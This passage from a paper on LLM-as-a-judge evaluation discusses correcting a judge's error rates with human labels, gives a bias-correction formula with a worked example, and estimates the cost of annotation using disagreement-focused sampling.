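A small human check can show that a judge is bad, but it shows little about which kinds of answers the judge misgrades. Hamidieh and colleagues checked 100 answers by hand and disagreed with the judge on fewer than 6%. About five disagreements are too few to show whether the judge tends to accept wrong answers that the model is confident about.

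Researchers can also use human labels to correct the judge's results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate how often a judge accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, correct the measured accuracy accordingly, and include the uncertainty of both samples in the confidence interval. If the judge accepts a share s of right answers and rejects a share t of wrong ones, a measured accuracy m corresponds to a true accuracy of

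$$a=\frac{m+t-1}{s+t-1}$$

The correction can fail if the judge's error rates were measured on answers unlike those being graded. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one set of error rates for two models can reverse a comparison between them. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of one model's right answers but only 80% of another's, and 10% of wrong answers from either. If the models are right 70% and 72% of the time, correcting both with the judge's error rates for the first model gives accuracy estimates of 70% and 63%.

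The same problem arises within a single model when the judge's error rates vary with confidence. Correcting ECE then requires separate error rates for each confidence bin, which takes many more labels. Feng and colleagues' two annotators reported spending 18 hours in total on 400 short answers, or nearly three minutes per answer. At that rate, labelling 100 answers in each of ten bins would take about 45 hours, while an ordinary LLM judge would grade the same 1,000 answers twice for about 80 cents.

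To reduce the work, annotators labelled only the 167 answers on which FactForm and the ordinary judges disagreed and a random 233 of the other 831. Giving each random answer more weight made it possible to estimate error rates for the whole set. The disputed answers were also harder for people to judge. Agreement between annotators had a kappa of 0.85 on the random answers and 0.50 on the disputed ones, and a third person had to decide 44 cases.
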